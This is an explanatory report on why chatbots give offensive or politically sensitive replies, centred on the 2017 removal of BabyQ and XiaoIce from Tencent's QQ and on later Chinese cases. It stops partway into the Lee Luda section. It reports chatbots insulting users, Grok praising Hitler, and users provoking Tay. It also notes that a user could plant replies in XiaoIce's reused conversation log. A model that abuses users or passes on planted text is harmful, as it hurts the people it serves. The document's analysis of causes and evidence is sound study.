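# Offensive and politically sensitive chatbot replies: what the BabyQ case and later incidents show about training data and filtering

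## How a chatbot's reply is made and where it can go wrong

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Companies have run chatbots on messaging services, social networks and websites for more than a decade. Every so often one insults a user, praises an extremist or breaks a political taboo, and its company takes it offline, patches it or apologises. In August 2017, for instance, the Chinese company Tencent removed BabyQ, made by the Beijing firm Turing Robot, and Microsoft's XiaoIce from its messaging service QQ after they gave unpatriotic answers. A reply depends on many people's choices and several pieces of software, and a problem at almost any point can make it offensive. Explanations tend to blame one thing, most often the text the chatbot learned from, and sometimes they are right.

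### Picking a reply and composing one

A retrieval-based chatbot picks its reply from a database of existing messages. It compares the incoming message with the stored ones, scores the candidates for fit and sends back the best. Typically, a person originally wrote the reply to someone else about a different subject. If the reply is offensive, an engineer can in principle find the entry and delete it.

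Most current chatbots compose their replies with a language model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

The model learns these probabilities from its training data, which is text that people wrote. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over that text, where xᵢ is the i-th token and P is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The average falls when the model gives high probability to the words people actually wrote, whether or not those words are polite. If people on the web commonly answer a certain remark with an insult, a well-trained model will rate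 that insult as likely.

Language models can also recite passages from their training data word for word, so the two methods overlap a little. To limit this, the developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model with unusually full public documentation, left about 2% of tokens out of the average. According to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), this suppressed recitation without hurting performance.

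### From web text to the screen

When a user asks a present-day chatbot "What do you think of our president?", most of what decides the answer happened months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

The main training stage is pretraining, which takes weeks or months and uses general text, mostly from the web. Apertus, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. A collection that large contains many remarks about presidents, from encyclopedia entries to plain abuse, and the model learns to continue all of them. It also learns slurs and conspiracy theories at this stage.

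Developers try to remove some unwanted text before training, a step called data filtering. A crude tool for this is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases used to discard any document that contains one. A more elaborate tool is a classifier, a model that assigns text to a category such as offensive or acceptable, often by scoring its toxicity, or how rude, hateful or abusive it is. The Apertus team trained classifiers for nine languages on examples already rated for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, and for violence and abuse. They then deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

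That should remove much of the worst invective about the president, but plenty will remain. The filter removes the same five per cent from a language whose web pages are mostly civil as from one whose pages are mostly uncivil, and most of the 1,811 languages got no toxicity filtering. None of the rated categories covers disrespect for a government. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of toxicity filters in general as often mixed.

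A pretrained model continues any text in the same style, including abuse. Fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller set of chosen data, sets how the model behaves in conversation. Developers train the model on example dialogues, or have people rate its answers and reward it for the ones they prefer. A model usually learns refusals (replies that decline to answer) at this stage, and developers can also teach it to answer the question about the president with a neutral summary. But if the example dialogues contain insults, or the raters like edgy answers, the model becomes more likely to produce them.

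The finished model then becomes part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. Two products built on the same model can therefore answer the same question differently.

A chatbot's reply depends partly on the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company running the product that the model reads before the user's message. An instruction to be blunt can lead an otherwise mild model to judge the president harshly, and an instruction to stay out of politics can prevent this. The user's messages also affect the reply. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) cite Tay, which Microsoft shut down in 2016, as a chatbot that users could provoke into unsafe replies.

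Many systems also fetch text while running, such as a news story about the president, and this text can make a reply offensive even when it comes from a respectable source. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Alana, a research chatbot that said "Santa Claus is definitely dead" while reading out a *Washington Post* article. That sentence is fine for most adults but less suitable for a six-year-old.

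Finally, an output filter may check the reply and block or replace it, either before the user sees it or shortly after. The replacement is often a scripted deflection, a prepared reply that changes the subject. Dinan and colleagues point out that "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but offensive as an answer to a hateful statement. A filter that checks the reply without the user's message will let it through.

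Offensive content can enter a reply in many ways, so a single cause is unlikely to explain every case. Dinan and colleagues consider it too simplistic to look for causes only in the data. They cite an experiment in which a chatbot trained on semi-automatically filtered text produced less offensive output but still responded badly when users abused it.

### Offensive to whom

Several kinds of chatbot reply get companies into trouble. Some are insults or slurs aimed at a person or group. Others are extremist statements that praise or repeat violent and hateful ideologies. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A third kind is political statements that offend a government or the public, which may contain no rude words.

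Research on chatbot safety has mostly dealt with insults and hate. Dinan and colleagues use "offensive" as an umbrella term for toxicity, hate speech and abusive language. They add that what counts as offensive is subjective, and that ideas of safe language vary between cultures and change over time.

Whether a chatbot's reply causes offense can depend heavily on where it is read. When a user asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, it answered "No", which was a scandal in Beijing but would have gone unnoticed in Toronto or Lagos. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, has an entry on the affair titled *Chinese Chatbots Question Communist Party*. It lists the allegedly harmed parties as Tencent, Microsoft, Turing Robot and the Chinese Communist Party, but does not include users.

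"No" would also get past any sensible blocklist and any toxicity classifier that scored the reply alone. To catch it, a filter has to take the question into account, and someone has to decide beforehand which questions are dangerous. That decision is political, and cleaning the training text does not remove the need to make it.

### Four kinds of evidence about causes

Many cases begin with a screenshot. A genuine one shows that a certain reply appeared on somebody's screen, but it gives almost no information about which part of the system failed. It seldom includes the whole conversation, so a reader cannot tell whether the user asked an innocent question or spent an hour coaxing the chatbot. Anyone can also fake a screenshot. Reuters, in *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017), described an image in which a chatbot called China's political system corrupt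 and useless, but said it could not verify the image.

Companies are better placed to know why a reply went wrong because they hold the logs, prompts and training data, but they also have reputations to protect. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn that a primary source can be authoritative about what an institution did and still be self-protective about responsibility. Tencent confirmed in 2017 that it had removed the two chatbots but declined to elaborate on why. xAI presented the Grok episode as a failure of content controls, and critics replied that the company had decided to weaken those controls, though the two accounts could both be true.

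There is often little or no official response to assess. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, of which only 48 carried a tag for a response from a developer, deployer or other body.

An audit tests deployed systems from the outside by asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. It can show how often a kind of reply comes up and how that varies with the wording, language, product or month. Other people can repeat it, which makes it far better evidence than a screenshot. But the auditor sees only the questions and the answers. If one chatbot insults the president and another changes the subject, the difference may come from the training data, the fine-tuning, the system prompt or a filter, and the auditor cannot tell these apart from the audit alone.

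Companies publish only some of the information that would help explain a chatbot's replies. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Audits also go out of date, because a product can change a great deal while keeping the same name.

To isolate a cause, researchers need to train the same model several times, changing only one thing, and compare the results. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) did this with web text filtered to different degrees, although it studied general quality and not offensiveness. It compared how well the trained models predicted text. Models trained on unfiltered text did better only when they were large enough and trained for long enough. Otherwise, models trained on filtered text did better.

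That reversal is a reason to be careful about generalising from such work. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost nobody can train one twice to test a claim about causes. Researchers instead use small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. Even the Apertus team, when choosing data for its own model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), compared most candidate mixtures on a model of 1.5 billion.

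### What the AI Incident Database records

Much of the public record of these episodes is in the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took aviation as a model. Deaths per passenger mile in commercial flight have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to the industry archiving and studying its failures.

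In the database, an incident is an event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part. Editors number each incident and attach the news articles, court filings or posts that document it. The BabyQ affair is Incident 66, with 16 reports. Each entry gives the date, what happened, the alleged developer and deployer, the allegedly harmed parties and the systems involved. To decide whether to include an event, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. They normally leave out a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it.

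In an entry, the editors summarise what sources allege or establish, without examining the chatbot itself. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers directly that an entry is not a finding about technical causes.

The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55% across AI of every kind. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain why such a rise does not show that the systems got worse. A raw count combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If use had doubled between those two years while reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by 22%. For most kinds of harm, there are no public figures on use that would allow this calculation.

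Reporting is also very uneven. An event reaches the database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises AI's part in it, records it and passes the record on, and if editors then pick it up and judge it to be in scope. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral and prompts a company statement, which is likely to be included. The same reply goes unrecorded if it is in a less widely read language and the user closes the window without reporting it.

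When the AI Incident Database started, no law required companies to report to it, and its first entries came largely from two people's lists of links and the top three pages of Google results, according to its *Initial Collection Methodology*. Comparisons between companies also depend on which incidents get noticed and reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That count may reflect how many people use ChatGPT, and how closely reporters watch it, more than how it behaves.

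What counts as one incident also varies. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries summarized warnings or statements about large numbers of users. A similar monitor run by the OECD held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460, though the two probably draw on much the same news. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded figure as a minimum for the true number of harms. This holds only if the reports are accurate, and a report based on a faked screenshot is not.

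## BabyQ and XiaoIce on Tencent's QQ in 2017

News reports in August 2017 mostly attributed BabyQ's replies to opinions the software had picked up from the internet. That may be right, but there is little evidence for it, and the only company that discussed its technology talked about a filter.

### From launch to removal

Tencent added two chatbots to QQ in March 2017, when the service had more than 800 million users. People could choose between BabyQ, a penguin, and XiaoIce, a little girl, according to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*. Microsoft had launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) lists more than 40 platforms that carried it, including WeChat, Tencent's other messaging service. Much of the press called it XiaoBing or Little Bing.

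It is less clear who built BabyQ. Reuters credited Turing Robot alone, but *My China Dream is moving to the United States*, published in the *South China Morning Post*'s This Week in Asia, described Tencent as a co-developer.

Both bots were meant for small talk. In April the official China News Service said they could discuss the weather and horoscopes and answer general knowledge questions. If a user asked BabyQ whether it had eaten, it replied that it had no appetite. The agency also warned that the bots could be "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", which proved fairly accurate. Gizmodo's *Revolutionary Chatbots Reportedly Go Rogue, Get Reeducation In China* (2017) reports that XiaoIce stopped discussing Donald Trump that month after it was reprogrammed, so someone was already steering at least one of the bots away from politics.

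By the end of July 2017, users were sharing screenshots of unpatriotic replies. *Rogue chatbots removed in China after giving "unpatriotic" answers* (Yeo, 2017) dates the first Chinese reports of a removal to 30 July. The foreign press followed on Wednesday 2 August, when the *Financial Times* found BabyQ gone from QQ but XiaoIce still there (reprinted as *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue*, BusinessLIVE, 2017). Tencent then said in a statement that "the group chatbot services are provided by independent third party companies" and that it was adjusting the services and would resume them after improvements.

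XiaoIce's removal is harder to date. In *Naughty chatbots and China's smoke-filled room*, Goldkorn (2017) summarised a report by the Chinese portal Sina that both bots were suspended for an unknown period. This Week in Asia printed a picture of a notice on QQ that read "The service is under maintenance." But in *Chinese Firm Reins in Rogue Chatbots After Unpatriotic Chatter*, Hincks reported that XiaoIce was accessible on Thursday. Tencent may have removed the two bots a few days apart, or Hincks may have meant XiaoIce on another platform. By Friday 4 August, Tencent had confirmed to Reuters that both were offline.

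Nobody has shown who decided on the removal. This Week in Asia could not establish whether Tencent censored itself or obeyed an order, and Turing Robot told the magazine it did not know about the removal. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* repeated online claims that the internet police had called in BabyQ's programmers to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning, but did not confirm them. China's cyberspace regulator did not answer Reuters.

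An order may not have been necessary, because the Communist Party was preparing for its congress that autumn and censorship was tightening. Qiao Mu, a former media professor in Beijing, told This Week in Asia that companies don't want to get into trouble.

### How well attested each reply is

The reply "No" has the best support. The *Financial Times* reported that a test bot on Turing Robot's website answered "No" to "Do you love the Communist party?", and Hincks says this test version of BabyQ was still accessible on the Wednesday. Oppenheim (2017), in *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party*, describes a screenshot on the social network Weibo with the same question and answer. The test bot and the screenshot are different kinds of evidence and they agree, although the website bot may not have been identical to the one on QQ.

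Most of the other famous lines have only screenshots behind them.

| Reply | Chatbot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "No", when asked if it loved the Communist Party | BabyQ | Financial Times report of a test bot on the developer's site; also a Weibo screenshot |
| A retort asking whether such a corrupt political system could last, after a user wished the party long life | BabyQ | Screenshots, including in Taiwan's *Apple Daily*; Reuters could not verify the exchange |
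| Democracy is a must | BabyQ | Screenshot in *Apple Daily*, according to the BBC |
| A patriot is someone who still wants to be Chinese despite corrupt officials, rising taxes and oppression | BabyQ | Screenshot, which Yeo translated |
| "My China dream is to go to America" | XiaoIce | Screenshot on Weibo |
| The Chinese dream is "a daydream and a nightmare" | XiaoIce | An exchange that Oppenheim quotes without giving its origin |
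| "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest", when asked about patriotism | XiaoIce | Financial Times report from 2 August, while the bot was still on QQ |

The best-documented XiaoIce reply is therefore an evasive one. The "China dream" reply, which plays on one of President Xi Jinping's slogans, may well be genuine, but no reporter seems to have got the bot to repeat it.

The "corrupt" reply appears in several English versions. In one the bot asks whether such a system can live long, and in another why it would wish long life to such a regime. These look like translations of a single Chinese sentence, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The news stories also share sources, so their number overstates the amount of independent evidence. Hincks, The Verge's *Chinese chatbots taken offline* (2017) and ABC News' *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017) all relied on the *Financial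 Times*, and Gizmodo combined the *Financial Times* story with those of Reuters and Radio Free Asia.

Some news reports confused the two chatbots. Gizmodo attributed two answers to BabyQ that Reuters had got from XiaoIce on WeChat. Radio Free Asia included the "Chinese dream" line among BabyQ's replies and described BabyQ as a Beijing company's product built on Microsoft's AI. Treating the two products as one makes it harder to work out what caused the replies.

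If the screenshots are genuine, two chatbots from different developers went wrong on the same service within the same few months. A bug in one developer's software could not explain both, so the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as drawing on similar Chinese text, weak handling of political questions, or users who had worked out what to ask.

### The proposed causes

Several people offered explanations that week, but almost none had any visible connection with the bots. The most quoted was Xiaofeng Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, who told the *Financial Times* that chatbots using machine learning "will pick up whatever is available on the internet" unless developers set clear guidelines. Wang compared BabyQ with Tay, which had begun posting racist messages on Twitter the year before. The Verge wrote that the cause was unclear but that the bots had probably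 learned the responses from people. ABC News said only that they might have learned from interactions with the public.

These accounts mix two ways a chatbot can learn such replies. It can learn them from web text collected before launch, in which case the problem is there from the first day and the developer can look for it. It can also learn them from what users type after launch, which lets a small group teach it slogans. Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur in Shenzhen, suggested to Radio Free Asia that BabyQ had access to data from outside China's controlled internet and had also learned from the million or so people it might have talked to.

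The first half of Zhang's theory assumes that text from inside the controlled internet would have been safe. Eric Liu, an analyst at the website China Digital Times, gave a reason to doubt this in VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024). A model trained on leftist Chinese websites that praise Mao Zedong would condemn the market reforms of Mao's successor Deng Xiaoping, which also breaks the official line. Censors also miss some posts. The remark about patriots and corrupt officials reads like a person's bitter joke, and a Chinese user could have posted it on a Chinese site.

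Others blamed the bots' design. A former Tencent employee told *Apple Daily* that the developers had built the service with universal values in mind rather than "Chinese characteristics", according to the BBC. Non-state media said that nobody had programmed the bots to handle tricky political exchanges, which made them a target for mischievous users. Crystal Fok, who ran a robotics platform in Hong Kong, told the *Financial Times* that chatbots struggle outside narrow jobs such as customer helplines. She said that "if it's not just a yes or no question, it's a problem", although the question that got BabyQ into trouble was a yes-or-no question.

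Tencent, Turing Robot and Microsoft do not appear to have published a technical explanation in English or Chinese. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Turing Robot declined to comment to Oppenheim. The closest thing to an explanation is an interview in which a Turing Robot representative told This Week in Asia that the company had censored sensitive conversations since it launched its chatbots, using a database of more than 100,000 words. It treated all political questions as sensitive, along with violence and sex. The representative said the government had not told the company to do this, "but we have our concerns".

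This is hard to reconcile with the "No". A blocklist of 100,000 words that covers politics should include "Communist Party", yet the test bot on Turing's own website had answered a question containing that phrase, apparently only a day before This Week in Asia ran its own tests. Maybe the filter was off for that version, or the list had a gap. The representative may also have overstated how thorough the filter was.

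The filter seems to have worked in places. On the same Wednesday, the *Financial Times* asked a test chatbot on Turing's site whether Taiwan is part of China, and it replied, "For this question, I don't know yet." That could be a scripted deflection or the stock reply for when the bot finds nothing suitable. A patchy filter would explain how BabyQ's "No" reached users, but not why the bot had that answer to give.

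### What the change of answers implies

The answers on Turing's website changed within days. On Thursday, *This Week in Asia* asked Tutu, another chatbot listed there, whether it liked the Communist Party, and Tutu asked to talk about something else. On Friday, Reuters asked BabyQ several times whether it liked the party, and it replied, "How about we change the topic". It also deflected questions about Taiwan and about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate who had died the month before.

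The bot repeated one evasion several times and dodged other political subjects, which suggests a rule that detects a topic and returns a prepared reply. If Turing had instead deleted the offending "No" from a database, the bot would have picked the next-best match, which might have been "Yes", "A little" or something worse. Retraining a small system on cleaner text might be possible in two days, but it would be an odd way to get such uniform answers. None of this is certain, since Reuters saw only the answers.

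If that reading is correct, Turing stopped the reply without changing the text the bot had learned from, so any problem in that text would have remained. The quick repair doesn't show whether the text was to blame. If Turing always meant to block political questions, it may never have expected the text to be politically safe, and the fault that mattered was the gap in the filter.

There is even less evidence about XiaoIce. On Friday Reuters tested a version on WeChat, which said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. Asked about Taiwan, it replied, "What are your dark intentions?" Asked for China's population, it declared its deep love for the nation instead of giving a number. According to This Week in Asia, a user asked a version of XiaoIce outside QQ what had happened to its QQ counterpart, and it called that an odd question. No reporter had published a test of the WeChat version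 from before the scandal, so these replies don't prove that XiaoIce had been re-educated, though they were widely taken that way. On the Wednesday, it had already dodged a question about patriotism on QQ. It may have evaded most political questions all along, with occasional slips that somebody photographed.

### Xu's questions to the bots

Xu (2018), in *Programmatic Dreams*, studied the censorship of the two chatbots with what Xu calls a technographic approach. Xu questioned the bots much as an ethnographer questions members of a community, treating them as "interlocutors and informants" and their replies as part of the evidence. According to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a survey of internet censorship, Xu found that both bots were aware of political topics unsuitable for public discussion and tried to avoid answering questions about them.

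The method works well for finding which subjects a chatbot evades, because anyone who asks can see the evasion, but it is much weaker at showing the cause. A chatbot of this kind normally cannot access its own blocklist. If a user asks whether someone censors it, it produces the answer the same way it produces small talk, and the answer may be no more reliable than BabyQ's remark about its appetite. "Aware" is best read to mean that the replies changed when certain topics came up.

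Even so, the finding fits Turing's claim that it filtered political questions and XiaoIce's evasive replies in the press tests. But if Xu's conversations took place after the bots were removed, Xu was talking to repaired versions. Xu also places the two bots on WeChat, while the press reports place them on QQ, and different versions of a chatbot can have different filters.

### Later Chinese cases

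The next well-known removal was of ChatYuan, one of the first wave of Chinese products modelled on ChatGPT. A Hangzhou company launched it on 3 February 2023. On 9 February it displayed a notice that it had suspended service for violating regulations, and later a second notice that mentioned only "system maintenance", according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023). Taiwan News reported that the suspension came three days after launch and that the company declined to comment.

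Screenshots showed ChatYuan calling Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and listing China's economic troubles, including a property bubble, weak investment and pollution. Users assumed that these replies had led to its shutdown. The company never confirmed this, and "violating regulations" could refer to many other things.

ChatYuan already had a keyword filter. When a user asked it to comment on Xi Jinping, it replied that the message contained forbidden terms. In another screenshot, however, it praised Xi as a great leader and reformist, so either the filter depended on the wording or someone changed it during the week. A keyword filter can also miss questions about the economy, since they need not contain any forbidden word. Another user asked ChatYuan to supply the missing last word of a slogan from the protests against China's Covid restrictions. The slogan rejected PCR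 tests and demanded freedom, but ChatYuan completed it with "virus", an exchange that a list of forbidden words could hardly have anticipated.

In October 2023, users accused a study assistant on a tablet for schoolchildren, made by the speech-technology company iFlytek, of producing an essay that called Mao "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. The company's shares fell 10% in a day, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters could not verify the original complaint, but a customer service representative told it that the company had dealt with the matter.

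This time the company's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, named a cause, saying through the Chinese outlet Cailianshe that a supplier had provided the content for a trial. He said the supplier and iFlytek staff had been punished and the company had strengthened its content review. If the content did come from a supplier, the essay may have been stored text that a person wrote, in which case a better language model would not have helped.

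Most coverage nevertheless presented the incident as a story about generative AI. Reuters concluded that such systems are unpredictable, and China Media Project's *China's AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024) later blamed iFlytek's language model, Spark. The chairman's account also suited iFlytek, which presented a new version of Spark on the day its shares fell and had good reason to keep the model from being blamed.

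The case with the best evidence about its cause involved a children's watch from the security company Qihoo 360. In August 2024, a parent in Henan province posted the watch's reply to the question of whether Chinese people are the smartest in the world. The reply mocked Chinese faces, called some Chinese people the stupidest in the world and credited Westerners with all high technology. It also suggested that China's claim to have invented paper, printing, gunpowder and the compass might be fabricated.

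Zhou Hongyi, the company's founder, apologised and said that the watch used technology from May 2022. He said it fetched answers from public websites rather than composing them with AI. The company advertised the watch as having AI voice support, which gave reason to doubt his explanation. RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch's Racist "AI Hallucination"* adds that in 2014 the firm had denied security flaws in a watch before admitting them. But VOA reports that the offensive reply began "The following is from 360 search", which is about as strong as evidence for Zhou's explanation could be without the company's logs.

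Much of the press called the reply a hallucination, the usual term for a language model making things up. Zhou added to the confusion by saying that even the latest AI hallucinates. But if the watch took its reply to the child from an abusive web page, the reply was not a hallucination. The company said it had removed the harmful information and was upgrading the watch to an AI version. By Zhou's own account, that version could also sometimes give nonsensical answers.

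Other makers had similar trouble that summer. OECD's *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, lists devices from Xiaomi and Little Genius as well as 360, and replies that slandered Mao and denied the Nanjing Massacre. The manufacturers blamed third-party data or unofficial firmware. Blaming a third party is convenient, but it could be true. Many of these products are assembled from other companies' search engines, databases and software, and the firm that sells them may never have read what those components contain, even though it chose them.

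In 2026 Tencent had scandals with its own chatbot, Yuanbao. Early in January a user asked it to debug some code, and it told the user to get lost and asked, "Can't you debug it yourself?" The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports the user's account that this happened twice within two hours and that none of the requests contained sensitive language. Tencent apologised for "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output".

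The following month, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture on Chinese New Year's Eve. After he asked for several changes, it replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent attributed this to abnormal outputs in conversations with several rounds of messages, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), and said it had taken immediate steps to correct the problem.

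These two replies were almost certainly real. Tencent apologised for both, and the January user published a screen recording, which is harder to fake than a screenshot. Describing an insult as a low-probability anomaly explains little beyond the fact that it was rare. The remark about multi-turn interactions is slightly more useful because it suggests that the length of the conversation mattered, which engineers can test. Neither explains where a coding assistant learned to tell people to get lost, or why no output filter caught an obscenity that almost any blocklist would contain.

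## Replies copied from stored conversations

When a chatbot copies its replies from a database, the cause of a bad reply should be easier to find than it was for BabyQ. Two such systems are well documented. Microsoft published XiaoIce's design, and South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Lee Luda, a chatbot that insulted lesbians, Black people and disabled people.

### How XiaoIce finds a reply

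*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, by four Microsoft researchers, describes a bot with the persona of an affectionate, funny 18-year-old girl. Microsoft chose this persona after collecting millions of people's conversations and labelling each person "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the people labelled "desired" were young women.

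Most of XiaoIce's replies come from a database of messages paired with the replies they got. The developers first gathered pairs from social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and news comments, all places where people argue about politics. After the bot launched in 2014, they added its conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018.

The developers then filtered the pairs. Software labelled each one with details such as its topic, emotions and the writer's apparent intention, partly from information about the web page it came from. The developers kept only pairs whose reply was empathetic and suited the persona, and removed personal data, garbled code, spelling mistakes and "inappropriate content". The paper doesn't define "inappropriate" or estimate how many bad pairs remained. A forum user's bitter joke about officials might well have passed the filter,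 since the persona includes a sense of humour.

When a user sends a text message, the system goes through these steps:

1. It rewrites the message so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion.
2. It searches the database for pairs whose stored message resembles the new one, in keywords or in meaning, and takes the replies from up to 400 of them as candidates.
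3. It searches a second database, of sentences from public lectures and quotations in the news, for up to 400 more.
4. A neural generator, which is an early kind of language model trained on the same message pairs, composes up to 20 new replies.
5. A ranking model scores all the candidates. It considers how well each one fits the latest message, the whole conversation and the persona. For a stored pair, it also considers how closely the old message matches the new one.
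6. The system picks at random among the candidates that score above a set threshold.

XiaoIce therefore combines retrieval with generation, which worked better than either method alone in a test on several thousand conversations. Human judges gave the lowest of three ratings, meaning irrelevant or unfeeling, to 35% of replies when the system used only stored pairs, 67% when it used only the generator, and 23% when it used both. Even the combined system must often have sent people replies that didn't suit the conversation.

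The ranking model learned from 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled from 0 to 2. A reply got 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would keep the conversation going and 2 if it would delight the user. There was no separate label for offensiveness. The labellers presumably gave a crude insult 0, but a cheeky remark about a politician could easily get 2. Microsoft also measured the whole system mainly by how long people kept talking to it, and jokes about forbidden subjects can keep a bored teenager talking.

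If XiaoIce has no valid candidate reply, it sends a scripted deflection such as "Let us talk about something else." The developers call this an "editorial response". XiaoIce also sends one when the software fails or times out, or when the user's message contains improper content. A check for improper content could have stopped a reply like BabyQ's "No" if Microsoft had counted questions about the Communist Party as improper.

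The developers write that even a plain "Yes" from XiaoIce could offend in some contexts, and that choosing good responses will remain hard "for many years to come".

None of this explains why XiaoIce disappeared from QQ in 2017. The first version of the XiaoIce paper is dated December 2018, sixteen months after the removal, and the final version appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020. The paper lists QQ as one of the bot's platforms but doesn't mention the removal. It describes the sixth generation of XiaoIce, from July 2018, while the bot on QQ was from an earlier generation. Microsoft may have added some of the filters because of what happened on QQ.

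### Copies of copies

By the time of the paper, XiaoIce was taking 70% of its replies from its own past conversations, so a reply it sent could be stored and used again. Suppose the bot takes a nasty joke from a forum and sends it in reply to a user's message. The log now contains that message and the joke as a new pair. If the pair passes the filter, the joke is attached to two different messages and can match a wider range of questions, and each further use can add another pair.

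Deleting the original forum post then no longer removes the joke. An engineer has to find every copy, which is easy enough with a text search if the copies are identical. But the neural generator learned from the same database and may produce a variant that the search would miss.

If 70% of replies had been copied from the log at every stage, about half of all replies (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) would have been copies of copies. The real figure was probably lower, because the log was smaller in the early years and can't have supplied as large a share.

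One advantage of the loop is that XiaoIce's own replies had already been through the filter and the ranking model, so they were probably more civil on average than fresh text from a forum. The developers seem to have thought so, since they describe the quality control as being "especially for the data collected from the Internet". But if a rare bad reply gets past the filter once, the filter will probably miss the same sentence again.

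The paper also does not make clear whether the bot reused only its own messages from these conversations or its users' messages as well. If it reused users' messages, a user could have planted a reply for the bot to send to other people.

### A small example

A bot can choose an unwanted reply even when its database contains no unpleasant text. Suppose a simple bot has three stored pairs of messages and replies, and a user asks it, "Are you proud of our country?" The bot scores each pair by dividing the number of different words that the question and the stored message share by the number of different words in the two together.

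| Stored message | Stored reply | Words in common | Words in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you proud of our team? | Not really. They've been cheating for years. | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Do you love our country? | Of course, it's my home. | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Which country has the best food? | Italy, obviously. | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |

The bot selects the first pair by a wide margin and accuses the nation's leaders of years of cheating, although the person who wrote the reply was complaining about football. A blocklist containing "party", "president" and "government" would not catch this, because none of those words appears in the question or the reply. A toxicity classifier would probably rate the reply as mild grumbling at worst. A relevance check would rate it highly, because it looks like a sensible answer to the question.

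Every repair has a drawback. The developer could delete the first pair, but its reply is a good answer about a football team, and the bot would then use the second match, which happens to be patriotic here. Blocking the word "country" would stop the question, but it would also stop harmless questions about food and holidays that contain the word.

Better matching would help somewhat. XiaoIce's search compares meanings as well as words, so it would probably treat "proud" and "love" as related and give the second pair a higher score. But XiaoIce picks at random among the good candidates. If this bot did the same with a threshold of 0.3 and equal chances, half the users who asked would get the patriotic answer and half the accusation. A reporter who asked once and got "Of course, it's my home" might wrongly conclude that somebody had faked the screenshot.

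The developer could instead have a classifier judge the question and the reply together. Jang, Kim and Park argue for something similar in *A New Dataset for Ethical Dialogue Generation in Multi-Turn Conversations*, because many unethical exchanges can't be recognised from single utterances and people can exploit this by spreading an attack over several messages. The classifier would still need examples of unacceptable combinations.

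### Lee Luda and the KakaoTalk messages

Scatter Lab, a South Korean startup, launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. According to Yonhap's *(News Focus) Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), it attracted more than 750,000 users in the 20 days before the company took it offline.

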